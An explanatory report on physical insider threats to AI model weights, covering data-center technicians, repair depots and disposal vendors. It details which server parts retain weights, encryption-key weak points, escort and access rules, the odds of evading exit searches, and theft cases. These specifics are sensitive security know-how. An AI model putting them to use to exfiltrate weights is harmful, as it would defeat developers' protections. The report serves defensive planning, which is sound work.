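# Data-center technicians, hardware repair and disposal vendors as an insider risk to AI developers

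## Who touches an AI developer's hardware, and why does physical access matter?

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on servers in data centers, and many people handle those servers. Crews install them, technicians replace failed parts, couriers take parts away for repair, and disposal firms resell or shred what is left. Many of these people do not work for the AI developer, but security specialists still count them as part of its insider risk, which is the risk that someone an organization has given access will harm it, on purpose or by mistake. The worst outcome is usually the theft of the model, and the second worst is the loss of confidential customer or staff data.

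### What the machines hold

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US research organization's study of weight theft that later work builds on, puts the weights of the largest models in the terabytes. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying the weights costs little by comparison. A thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), but RAND regards neither as much of an obstacle. A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

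Accelerators, which are processors that do many calculations at once, handle the arithmetic for AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google also designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A server for large models typically has several accelerators and an ordinary processor that runs the operating system. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) identifies accelerators as the component that most changes the security problem when a data center starts running AI.

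Memory holds the data a processor is working on. An accelerator usually has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks of chips inside the same package, while the server's main memory is in modules that a technician can remove. A model's weights have to be in memory while it runs, and they are unencrypted unless the hardware has special protection. Memory loses its contents when the power is cut, but not all of them immediately.

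Storage, mostly solid-state drives and in some systems hard disks, keeps data when the server's power is off. The weights stay there between runs, possibly along with logs, customer data and checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). RAND warns in particular about leftover checkpoints and "temporary" copies, because a security team cannot guard a copy it has forgotten. Many server drives are designed to slide out of the front of the machine in seconds, because drives fail and someone has to replace them.

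### One server and the people who handle it

A new server may well arrive at a large AI site while building crews are working there. When TIME (2026) investigated accidents at the Stargate data centers in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of a $500 billion project for OpenAI and its partners, it questioned contractors including Kiewit and MMR, and MMR also mentioned its own subcontractors and "trade partners" in its reply. The installers who bolt servers into racks and cable them handle all of the equipment, and they may work for the server's maker, a rack-assembly firm, or a staffing agency. The server holds no model weights yet, so the worry is that an installer might add an unwanted device. A site manager inspects the workmanship, but that is not the same as checking for such a device.

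Once the server is running, data-center technicians maintain it by reseating cables and replacing drives, memory modules and accelerators. If the developer rents space in someone else's building (colocation), the landlord's staff may do this work on request, a service known as remote hands. Equinix's *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026) describes thousands of staff working around the clock at the company's colocation sites. A company that owns its data centers may also use outside workers. Data Center Dynamics reported around 2021 that Google was staffing its data centers with growing numbers of temps, vendors and contractors, many of them on short contracts doing the same work as employees. Computer Weekly's *Union claims Google datacentre contractors in US face repercussions* describes a technician who worked there through the agency Modis. Google may have changed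 its arrangements since. Cameras and door logs normally cover the hall, but a technician with a repair ticket has a legitimate reason to open a machine and, on a night shift, may be alone while doing it.

When a technician can't fix a fault, the manufacturer sends a field engineer, who works for the manufacturer or for a service company it has hired. The engineer brings tools and sometimes a laptop with diagnostic software. The engineer should open only the machine listed on the repair ticket, normally with an escort from the site.

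Power and cooling contractors don't need to open the servers, and neither do cleaners, who commonly work for a facilities company, but they all need to enter the same rooms. RAND points out that a vendor can pose a risk even if its service has nothing to do with the sensitive system, because access to the room is enough. Guards go nearly everywhere, though they are supposed to touch nothing, and they may also be contractors. Data Center Dynamics covered a labor complaint involving two security officers at Google sites in North and South Carolina who worked for the security firm Allied Universal. Guards do much of the monitoring, and the person who reviews their rounds may work for the same contractor.

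When a part fails or a whole server gets old, it leaves the building with a courier, who should handle only a sealed crate and may be supervised only by a tracker. Hardware is exposed to theft on this leg. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reports expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the total in the hundreds of millions and describes hacked accounts and faked GPS signals. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes the targeting of trucks on the road from Silicon Valley to Southern California. These are thefts of valuable hardware, and a new accelerator carries no model weights, but failed and retired parts also travel by road and could be stolen the same way.

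A failed part often goes back for repair (a process usually called an RMA) to a depot run by the manufacturer or one of its subcontractors, possibly in another country. Depot staff can power the part up, test it, refurbish it or scrap it, usually with nobody from the AI developer present. The rest of the server eventually goes to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) vendor, a firm that collects retired equipment and resells, recycles or destroys it. The vendor's workers handle everything that remains, including any drives. Unless the customer sends someone to witness the destruction, its only evidence that the equipment was destroyed is paperwork.

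So supervision tends to be thinnest late in the server's life, after the machine has had years to accumulate something worth taking.

### A workforce in short supply

It is hard to say how many of these people work for which employers. The AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs*, an advocacy document, urges localities to make data centers report each year how many employees, subcontractors and temporary workers they have, which suggests that these figures are not routinely available. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Expansion Poses High Risk of Child Labor Issues* lists heavy reliance on subcontractors and labor brokers among the risks of the U.S. data-center expansion but gives no count.

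The evidence on staff shortages is better. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and that 28% had lost staff to competitors. Skills gaps were widest in electrical work and junior operations, at 38% each. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) found that turnover was highest among junior staff, and higher at colocation companies than at firms running their own sites. The head of Broadstaff, a recruiter that works with Oracle and Verizon, told Fortune (2026) that demand for electricians and technicians had surged.

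This means that the set of people with badges keeps changing, and an operator struggling to fill shifts probably has less time for vetting and fewer experienced people to act as escorts. None of this shows that new hires or contractors are more likely to steal. The surveys cover data centers in general, so sites that hold the most valuable weights may be better staffed, or worse staffed because they are new and very large.

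### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider anyone an organization has ever authorized to use its resources, including equipment, or who has inside knowledge of them, regardless of who employs them. Its examples of people with badges include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair persons. A technician who left last month is also an insider, and a depot worker handling the developer's drive seems to be one too. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's updated guide adds material on access control and visitor screening, and advises organizations to prevent unescorted entry after an involuntary departure.

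Insiders can pose a risk through malice, bribery, coercion or carelessness. A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance. A bribed or coerced insider acts for somebody else, and may not know for whom. RAND stresses that a recruiter can pose as anybody and can present a payment as a fee for trying out a new product. Coercion can start with a request to copy one file, followed by a threat to report the person who copied it. A careless insider does not intend harm. CISA's examples include letting someone follow them through a secure door and losing a portable storage device.

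An impostor has no real authorization and so is not an insider by definition. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices that record keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Impostors still matter here because guards have to deal with both impostors and insiders, and because the distinction is not always clear. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz. If those accounts are right, he had real authorization, obtained under false pretenses.

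### An account and a hand on the machine

Logical access means having an account on a machine, with software controlling what the user can read, change or copy. Physical access means being able to touch the machine. An organization can grant either without the other, so a technician with no account on a server may still be allowed to take it apart.

Software permissions do not stop that technician, because the operating system enforces them only while it is running. When an engineer tries to open a file, the operating system checks the account, allows or refuses the request, and can log it. Someone who removes the drive and reads it in another computer never makes that request, so the log may show that a drive disappeared but not what anyone did with it. Removing the drive also bypasses limits on network traffic. RAND counts the size of the weights as a help to defenders, since terabytes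 are hard to send out unnoticed, and at its higher levels of security it wants hardware that caps the rate of output, but that cap does not apply to a drive that someone carries out of the building.

Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, provided the key is kept somewhere else. But RAND points out that an attacker can also leave a hidden device behind, which waits until a legitimate user types a password or opens the data, then records it or passes it on. Such equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for about $180, with a concealed chip that gives remote control of a computer. These examples concern ordinary PCs. Hardly anybody types at a server in a rack, so a device there would have to wait for the machine to unlock its own data. RAND concludes that in most cases, physical access to a system can become meaningful access to the information on it.

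Physical attacks are riskier for the attacker than remote ones, because the attacker is easier to catch and often faces heavier penalties. RAND thinks capable adversaries can avoid much of that risk by hiring local criminals anonymously. An insider has a reason to be on site, so their presence is easier to explain than a burglar's.

### RAND's levels and its list of physical routes

By 2023 some AI companies had published policies tying security to how dangerous a model might be, but RAND found that these did not yet include concrete security plans. RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker a system at that level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

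| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Main physical protections for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Those of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Guards, entry for authorized people only, restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
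| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guarding, meticulous logs of all access, no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Much heavier guarding, supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections |

The scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND states that SL2 excludes them and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2, with guards at the gate and a visitor book, and still have little protection against a technician the guards admit. Supervision of everybody appears only at SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024, though the SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for it. The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously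 hinder a top-priority state operation. Later work has still adopted the scale, including Lee's framework, which makes physical access one of its six layers of security.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. One category, unauthorized physical access, has seven routes:

- **Direct physical access to sensitive systems.** The attacker breaks in, talks a way past the desk, or comes in as maintenance, cleaning or support staff. RAND puts discarded equipment here as well.
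- **Malicious placement of portable devices.** Someone leaves a USB stick where an employee will find it and plug it in.
- **Physical access to devices in other locations**, such as a laptop in a hotel room.
- **Evasion of physical access control systems**, for instance by hacking the locks or cameras.
- **Penetration of physical hardware security**, which means defeating chips that resist tampering.
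- **Armed break-in.** Robbers at a Chicago data facility overpowered the guard and took servers, in the fourth burglary there in two years.
- **Military takeover.** Soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

Most people who handle a server during its life fall under direct physical access, one of RAND's seven attack routes. RAND describes storage discarded without being wiped or destroyed as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. It does not name repair depots under any of the seven routes. A bribed depot worker would fit partly under physical access, partly under supply chain, which covers vendors with access to information, and partly under human intelligence, which covers bribes and extortion. Anyone working through the routes one at a time could therefore easily overlook this kind of insider. The experts gave widely varying estimates of how feasible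 the physical routes are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

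## Which parts of an AI server hold weights or data, and for how long?

An insider's gain from taking a server part depends on what the part stores. Some parts lose their data when the power goes off, others hold only firmware, and a few can store an entire model. The DGX B300, a current server with eight accelerators, is a convenient example because its user guide includes a full parts list (NVIDIA, 2025).

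Some manufacturers also issue statements of volatility, which list the components of a machine that can store data and show which of them keep it without power. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, covers dozens of chips, including the purpose of each and whether ordinary software can write to it. It leaves out optional components that the customer chooses. It also doesn't list the accelerators or the main drives, which are the parts most likely to hold weights.

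| Part | Capacity | Keeps data without power? | What it typically holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 8 × 288 GB | No | Weights in use, users' current requests |
| Main memory | 2 to 4 TB | No | Weights on their way to the accelerators, training state, keys in use |
| Data drives | 8 × 3.84 TB | Yes | Cached weights, checkpoints, training data |
| Boot drives | 2 × 1.92 TB | Yes | Operating system, logs, crash dumps, stored passwords |
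| Firmware chips | Up to tens of megabytes each | Yes | Startup code and settings |
| Security chip (TPM) | Tiny | Yes | Encryption keys |
| Management controller | 8 GB in Dell's server | Yes | Its own software, accounts, logs |
| Network cards | Small | Yes | Firmware and settings |
| Network switches | One small drive | Yes | Operating system, network configuration |
| Shared storage | Outside the server | Yes | Complete weights, checkpoints, user data |

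### Memory

Weights stay in HBM for as long as the model is loaded, which could be weeks for a popular one. Main memory can hold nearly as much of the model as HBM. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that moves part of the training state from the accelerators to main memory to save space on the accelerators. After a failure, healthy servers also copy their share of the model into main memory so recovering servers can fetch it.

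Dell classes memory modules as volatile, though they take a short time to go blank after losing power. A more common problem than this delay is that software copies their contents to storage that keeps data without power. When a program crashes, the system may write a core dump, a copy of what was in memory at the time. Lenovo notes that its current storage systems keep core dumps on their boot device. Dell's server can have a drive controller with an 8 GB flash chip, where the controller saves its cache if the power fails. Pieces of the weights can therefore remain on a server even if the developer doesn't intend to store them there.

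NVIDIA offers a service that lets customers keep failed parts they cannot give up because of "the possibility of sensitive data being kept within their system memory" (*Value Add Support Services*). One version covers only solid-state drives, and a broader one also covers network switches. Under NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), customers could even keep the whole sled of old GPUs after an upgrade. The datasheet doesn't identify any chip on the sled that would retain data, so NVIDIA may have been accommodating cautious customers rather than responding to a known leak.

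### Drives

The eight data drives add up to about 31 TB, or 13 times the server's HBM. NVIDIA calls them cache storage because they usually hold local copies of files that would be slow to fetch repeatedly over the network. A background program called cachefilesd can make those copies automatically. RAND's warning about forgotten "temporary" copies applies here because a weights file read once from shared storage could remain on the local drives long after the job ends.

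Boot drives get less attention, but each has room for a 1 TB model. NVIDIA's *M.2 NVMe Boot Drive Replacement* explains that the two drives mirror each other, so either one holds a complete copy of the data. That includes logs and any password or access token an administrator has saved in a file. A stolen token might be worth more than a fragment of the weights if it still gives access to the shared storage.

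Larger systems have the same kinds of parts in greater numbers. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack that links 72 accelerators. In Lenovo's version, each tray holds four accelerators, up to eight data drives and a boot drive. A full rack could therefore have 144 data drives with a combined capacity of roughly 550 TB, compared with the 20 TB of HBM that GIGABYTE lists for its version.

### Controllers, network equipment and shared storage

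The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely, even when the main machine is off. It has its own accounts and event logs, and on the DGX B300 it sits on a replaceable module. Weights are unlikely to end up there, because in Dell's server its storage is 8 GB, less than 1% of a 1 TB model, and ordinary programs cannot write to it. It does store passwords, though, so if an operator used the same administrator password on every server, losing one old module could expose the whole fleet.

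Network cards have flash memory for their firmware. In *Letter of Vloatility* [sic], a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asking about two older cards learned that NVIDIA would supply a letter on request stating whether they retain user data. On the DGX B300, the main network cards are in the same tray as the accelerators, so a technician who removes the tray also removes the cards. The server also has two BlueField-3 cards for its storage and management networks. These are small computers with their own processors and flash memory, and could hold credentials for those networks.

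Switches hold weights only briefly as they pass them along, but they also contain drives. According to NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches, the drive is encrypted with a password that may be the default, and wiping the drive destroys the switch's configuration. A thief who read the drive would learn the network's layout, which is useful for planning an attack, but would not get a copy of the model.

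Shared storage is the one place that normally holds everything, including old versions. In Meta's system, the accelerators write a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 training steps, or roughly every half hour at about 20 seconds a step. Each checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state. The optimizer state is the set of running figures that training uses to adjust the weights, and it usually takes up more space than they do. A single drive from a large storage system normally has only scattered pieces of any file, but the people who maintain the system can reach all its drives.

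### How much of a model is in one part?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 TB of weights. That size is realistic, since Salpekar and colleagues mention debugging a model with 2 trillion parameters. One 3.84 TB data drive could hold three copies of the weights, but no single accelerator could hold a full copy, because 1 TB is about three and a half times the HBM of a B300.

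Developers therefore split a model into shards, and each accelerator holds one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a 405-billion-parameter model, describes splitting individual tables of weights between accelerators and assigning different layers to different accelerators. If the 1 TB model is split evenly among the eight accelerators of one server, each holds 125 GB.

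A data drive may hold all of the model, part of it or none, depending on how the developer caches the model and how the server spreads files across its drives. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* says that the data drives in its recent servers generally form a RAID 0 array, which splits each file into small chunks and writes them to all the drives in turn. One drive from an array of eight therefore holds an eighth of each large file, with gaps between the chunks.

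| How the server caches the model | On one data drive | In one accelerator while powered |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, whole file on one drive | 1 TB (100%) | 125 GB (12.5%) |
| Full copy, spread over eight drives | 125 GB (12.5%) | 125 GB (12.5%) |
| Sharded: four servers cache a quarter each, spread over eight drives | 31 GB (3.1%) | 31 GB (3.1%) |
| No caching: weights go straight from shared storage into memory | None, apart from stray copies | 125 GB (12.5%) |

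In the sharded case, the model runs on 32 accelerators across four servers instead of on eight accelerators, so each accelerator holds a smaller share. If those servers did not spread files over their drives, one lost drive could expose a quarter of the model. An accelerator holds effectively none of the model by the time it is in transit with a courier.

A single shard will not run as a model, although a competitor might learn something about the design from it. Collecting the rest from random drive failures would be slow. If each discarded drive held one of eight shards, picked at random, a thief would need about 22 drives on average to get all eight, because later drives would mostly duplicate earlier ones. The shards would also have to come from the same version of the model. But an insider in the data hall can choose which drives to take, and when a server caches the full model, all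 eight shards are in that machine, so sharding gives little protection if the whole server is lost.

### Encryption depends on where the key is

Encryption at rest means that data are stored on the drive in scrambled form and can't be read without a key. The DGX B300's data drives are self-encrypting, meaning that each drive encrypts what it writes and decrypts what it reads, using a key inside the drive. But according to IBM's *NVMe Device Locking Policy services*, the company's self-encrypting drives leave the key unprotected until an administrator sets a locking policy. Until then, the drive decrypts its contents for anyone who plugs it in.

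Locking means the drive requires a password after it loses power. On NVIDIA's servers, an administrator has to install the software, set the passwords and turn locking on. After that, a drive locks when someone removes it. The protection depends on the password, which has to be stored where the server can retrieve it.

By default, NVIDIA's software stores the drive passwords in a protected file, called a vault, on the server. A thief who takes one data drive gets a locked drive, but a thief who takes the whole server also gets the vault, and the software unlocks the drives automatically once the machine has started. A repair depot or disposal firm that receives a complete server could gain access to the data in the same way, unless the customer has first erased the drives or removed the vault.

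Administrators can instead keep the vault in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip for storing keys. NVIDIA prefers this, mainly because the passwords then survive a reinstallation of the operating system. It also keeps the passwords off the boot drives, so stealing a boot drive and a data drive together is no longer enough to read the data. But the TPM still leaves with the server. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780* specifications list it as soldered to the management module, so replacing that module would send the TPM out of the building while the drives stayed behind. That does no harm by itself, but the drives may later go to the same repair firm.

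The other choice is a separate key server, which sends the key over the network when a machine starts. Lenovo recommends running it on a different system from the one that holds the data. A stolen server then cannot unlock its drives unless it can still reach the key server and log in, and the operator can cut off its access. Only this arrangement protects a complete server after it leaves the data center, though it does not protect weights in the memory of a running machine.

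NVIDIA's documented procedures could undo some of this protection. Its locking software does not manage boot drives, so the operator has to encrypt those by other means. The standard procedure is to return a failed boot drive to NVIDIA unless the customer has paid to keep it. The instructions for replacing a data drive begin with a command that turns off locking on all the drives, so a failed drive that still responds to commands may well leave the server unlocked. NVIDIA's *E1.S NVMe Data Drive Replacement* directs customers to return failed data drives too. A careful operator would destroy the key before returning the drive, but this is harder to confirm on a faulty drive.

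### How many parts leave?

Hardly anyone publishes counts of the parts that leave AI data centers, but some developers publish how often hardware interrupts training. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, HBM caused 72 and solid-state drives caused only 3. Meta's report lists the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but the correct figure is 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the misprint.

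Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives the cluster's size as 16,384 GPUs. At the reported rate, the 220 GPU and HBM faults would come to about 1,490 a year, or 9 per 100 GPUs. The three drive faults would come to about 20 a year, or one per 100 servers if each server had eight GPUs.

Some faults do not require replacing hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures without changing the hardware, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. Some memory errors stop a program but leave the accelerator usable. NVIDIA can also permanently switch off a faulty HBM channel during the tests that precede a return, and the accelerator then goes back into service.

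Newer figures from Meta show a lower fault rate for accelerators and a higher one for drives. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. HBM caused 155 interruptions, faulty GPU computation 50 and solid-state drives 30. Assuming eight GPUs per server again, these counts imply about 3 faults a year per 100 accelerators and nearly 4 drive faults a year per 100 servers. Both rates are probably underestimates, because another 122 interruptions are classed as "PCIe device", a category that includes both GPUs and drives.

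Most of the improvement came from fewer interruptions caused by faulty GPU computation, while the HBM rate fell only a little. Meta attributes part of the improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. That would reduce interruptions but not necessarily repairs, since someone still has to deal with the isolated GPU. A firmware bug had also forced drives into read-only mode, which complicates security because the data may still be readable but cannot be overwritten.

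The improvement may not last as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, almost three times as many per server as in the smaller job. If the mix of causes were the same, the accelerator rate would be back near 9%. Memory may be part of the reason. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100 GPUs as on the older A100, which has less than half as much HBM.

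Other operators' failure rates are hard to compare, partly because it is unclear whether the percentages refer to GPUs or servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily rate from 2% to 0.1%. That twentyfold drop at one site suggests that a new cluster loses far more parts than an established one.

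A rough estimate is still possible for a site with 100,000 accelerators in servers like the DGX B300, which would have 12,500 servers and 125,000 drives. At 3% to 9% a year, it would have 3,000 to 9,000 accelerator faults. Going by the two studies in *Leto*, 27% to 77% of those faults would need more than a restart, or roughly 800 to 7,000 accelerators a year (2 to 19 a day). Some of these accelerators would need only a reset, and the studies covered failures of all kinds, so the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

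Failed drives would be fewer but more revealing, since they keep their data. The interruption counts leave out many of them, because a job can often continue without a cache drive or one of two mirrored boot drives. If we assume that 1% of the drives fail each year, technicians would remove 1,250 from the servers. If the operator replaced its servers every five years, it would retire far more drives, an average of 25,000 a year, most of them still working.

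## How do escort and access rules work, and where do they fail?

By the estimates above, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace roughly 5 to 22 accelerators and drives a day, and each replacement lets somebody open a machine that may hold weights. Operators can't avoid this, so they try to control who enters, who watches them, and what they carry in and out.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the fullest public set of rules in its catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Federal agencies have to follow it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. The catalog leaves some decisions to each organization, including when visitors need an escort, who may approve the removal of a part, and how often somebody reviews the door logs, so two sites can both comply and still differ a lot in how well they protect a server. It covers computer systems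 in general. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) looks for security gaps at AI sites, drawing on earlier work on supercomputers.

### One visit, step by step

Suppose a data drive fails in a server that runs a large model, and the manufacturer sends an engineer to replace it.

The visit starts with a work order. NIST calls for the operator to approve all maintenance and for a designated person to explicitly approve any part leaving the site for repair. If the order lists the server, the slot and the drive's serial number, a guard with no technical training can check whether the engineer is carrying the right drive.

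A guard at the entrance checks the engineer's identity and looks for their name on the access list. The visitor record should include the engineer's employer, the purpose of the visit and the times of arrival and departure. A stricter, optional rule requires two forms of identification. An engineer who comes at short notice may not be on the list, so NIST allows a temporary credential that is valid for one use or a very short period. These checks are meant to stop impostors and don't stop a genuine engineer who has taken a bribe.

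The site inspects visitors' tools for modifications and scans any media containing diagnostic software for malicious code. A scan can find known malicious programs, but it won't find a chip hidden inside a cable. The site could avoid much of this problem by lending visitors its own tools. Those tools would also stay behind when the visitor leaves, which matters because a laptop that has run diagnostics may contain data from the server. NIST gives the operator four options for such equipment: verify that it holds none of the organization's information, wipe or destroy it, keep it on site, or get an official to authorize an exemption allowing its removal.

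The escort takes the engineer to the rack and stays there to make sure the engineer opens only the right server, removes only the failed drive and plugs in nothing unexpected. After the repair, the operator has to check that any security controls the work might have affected still function. For this repair, the operator also has to turn drive locking back on, because NVIDIA's replacement procedure switches it off.

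The maintenance record should name the escort and list everything the engineer removed or replaced. Counting parts on the way in also helps, because an engineer who arrives with three spare drives could otherwise leave with four old ones.

NIST offers exit searches as an optional control and lets each organization decide how often to search and whether to choose people at random. If guards search one visitor in ten at random, a thief who takes one drive has a 90% chance of getting out without being searched. A thief who needs all eight drives from a server and takes one per visit still has a 43% chance of never being searched.

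Finally, someone reviews the access logs for suspicious activity. NIST's examples include visits outside normal working hours, unusually long stays and repeated visits to areas where the person does not normally go. NIST does not require anyone to watch the cameras live, and most organizations use recordings to investigate afterward. This is reasonable for stolen equipment, which the police might recover, but less useful for model weights, because a thief could have copied them by the time anyone watches the video.

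### Does the escort have to understand the work?

NIST's control on maintenance personnel requires the organization to choose supervisors who have both the necessary access rights and the technical competence to supervise the work. Security guards and receptionists would normally have only the access rights.

FedRAMP's *Maintenance*, a page of requirements from the program that authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, sets out a stricter version of the control. Technicians without the right clearance or approval must work under an escort who is fully cleared and "technically qualified". Before they start, the operator must also clear the server's memory and remove or disconnect all storage that keeps data without power, then secure it. If that is impossible for some component, the operator must devise another safeguard.

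For an AI developer, removing the drives before a repair is more valuable than escorting the outside engineer. If staff take out the eight data drives and two boot drives before the engineer replaces an accelerator, very little is left to steal, and a moment's inattention by the escort matters much less. If a drive itself has failed, the developer's own staff could replace it. However, FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of controls, requires only the escort, so a cloud company could meet it while an outside engineer works next to drives full of customer data.

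For classified systems, NIST has further options that require technicians to be US citizens and to hold clearances at least as high as the classification of the information on the system. A private developer whose weights are not classified can choose whether to apply similar rules.

NIST's rule on escorting visitors does not apply to people with permanent access credentials, because NIST does not count them as visitors. This exempts a contractor's technician who works at the site every day and has a permanent badge. Cleaners and building maintenance staff can also go unescorted if they have the required authorization. The escort rules therefore cover mainly occasional visitors, and the people who open servers most often may work unescorted.

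### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would close most of this gap by requiring escorts for nearly everyone. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI developers, data-center companies and government specialists, wrote the draft, version 0.1, as a set of additions to NIST's catalog. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

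All the hardware that can reach the protected models would be in "Red Zones", windowless enclosures with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling. Staff would have one of five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest, SenL-5, could enter a Red Zone without an escort. But two authorized people would still have to be present at all times (two-person integrity). Anyone else, including employees one level lower and vendors, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit and a log of everything they did.

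Every entrance and exit would have a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors where the site verifies one person at a time and sensors detect anyone trying to follow them in. A mantrap makes it hard to use a borrowed badge or slip in behind a colleague, but it will not by itself detect a drive in someone's pocket.

The plan depends on having enough SenL-5 staff. Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for vacations and sickness. Each would have to complete a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, be interviewed, supply references for the developer to interview, and be screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether it can be good enough without government help.

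Government clearances would not be an easy substitute. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) argued that the US clearance process is too slow for the AI industry and that developers can't realistically switch to an all-citizen staff. Thiergart also informally estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2, which does not cover insider threats. They may have improved since May 2025, but reaching SL5 would have been a very large step for them at the time.

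The draft deliberately covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, custom hardware and vetting programs. It leaves component disposal to existing baselines, along with everything in NIST's control families on maintenance and media protection. So it has strict new rules about who may stand next to a server, but none about inspecting the engineer's tools or wiping a drive before it goes for repair. Later versions will map the draft to those baselines in detail.

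### Hard cases

Escorts can fail because they don't know what to look for. If one of a server's two mirrored boot drives fails and the engineer removes the healthy one, an untrained escort sees a person replacing a boot drive, as the work order describes. Checking the serial number would catch this, so good paperwork can partly make up for a lack of expertise. But an escort would need to know a lot about the server to notice an extra board or an unusual cable, and even an expert could not see a chip concealed inside a replacement part.

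NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of requiring two people's approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A fire or coolant leak may qualify, but a failed accelerator does not, since the operator can usually move the work to another server and wait until morning for a qualified escort. Downtime is expensive, however, so a manager may be tempted to treat an ordinary fault as an emergency. Night visits are also less conspicuous in a data center than in an office, because data centers are staffed overnight.

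**One escort for several visitors.** Neither NIST's escort controls nor the SL5 draft's rule limits how many visitors one escort can take. Server racks are usually taller than a person and stand in long rows, so an escort can't watch two engineers in different aisles. Continuous escort should probably mean that the escort can see everyone's hands, which for most jobs would limit each escort to one or two visitors. This would be very expensive at a site with hundreds of construction workers, where it might be better to finish building a hall before putting model weights in it.

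Two-person integrity requires two people to work together and assumes that at least one of them is honest. NIST suggests rotating the people who share such duties to make collusion harder. For example, 20 eligible people can form 190 different pairs. If two of them are conspiring and managers choose a pair at random for each of three daily shifts, the conspirators would work together about once every two months on average. Rotation would therefore delay them, but it wouldn't stop them if they were willing to wait.

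The SL5 draft is also unclear about whether an escorted engineer counts as the second person. If so, a bribed engineer would need help from only one SenL-5 employee, possibly a friend willing to look away. Requiring two SenL-5 employees for every vendor visit would be safer but would double the demand for people who are already hard to find.

In September 2026 the FBI arrested a US Customs and Border Protection supervisor in Maine on charges of stealing parts from government computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, the supervisor allegedly took processors, memory modules and hard drives from at least 46 machines at three border facilities, replaced them with inferior parts, and traded the originals for store credit. The estimated damage was $105,800. However, *US border agent charged with stealing computer parts at Maine office* (Weidmayer,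 2026) places all 46 computers at a single port of entry, Calais. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

The supervisor did some IT support but had been told in writing, "Please do not move any computers or computer parts." During the midnight shift, hidden cameras reportedly recorded the supervisor opening computers after taking them to a training room. Visitor rules would not have helped, because the supervisor worked there. Checking serial numbers would have helped, but counting parts would not, because each machine still had a processor and memory, though worse ones.

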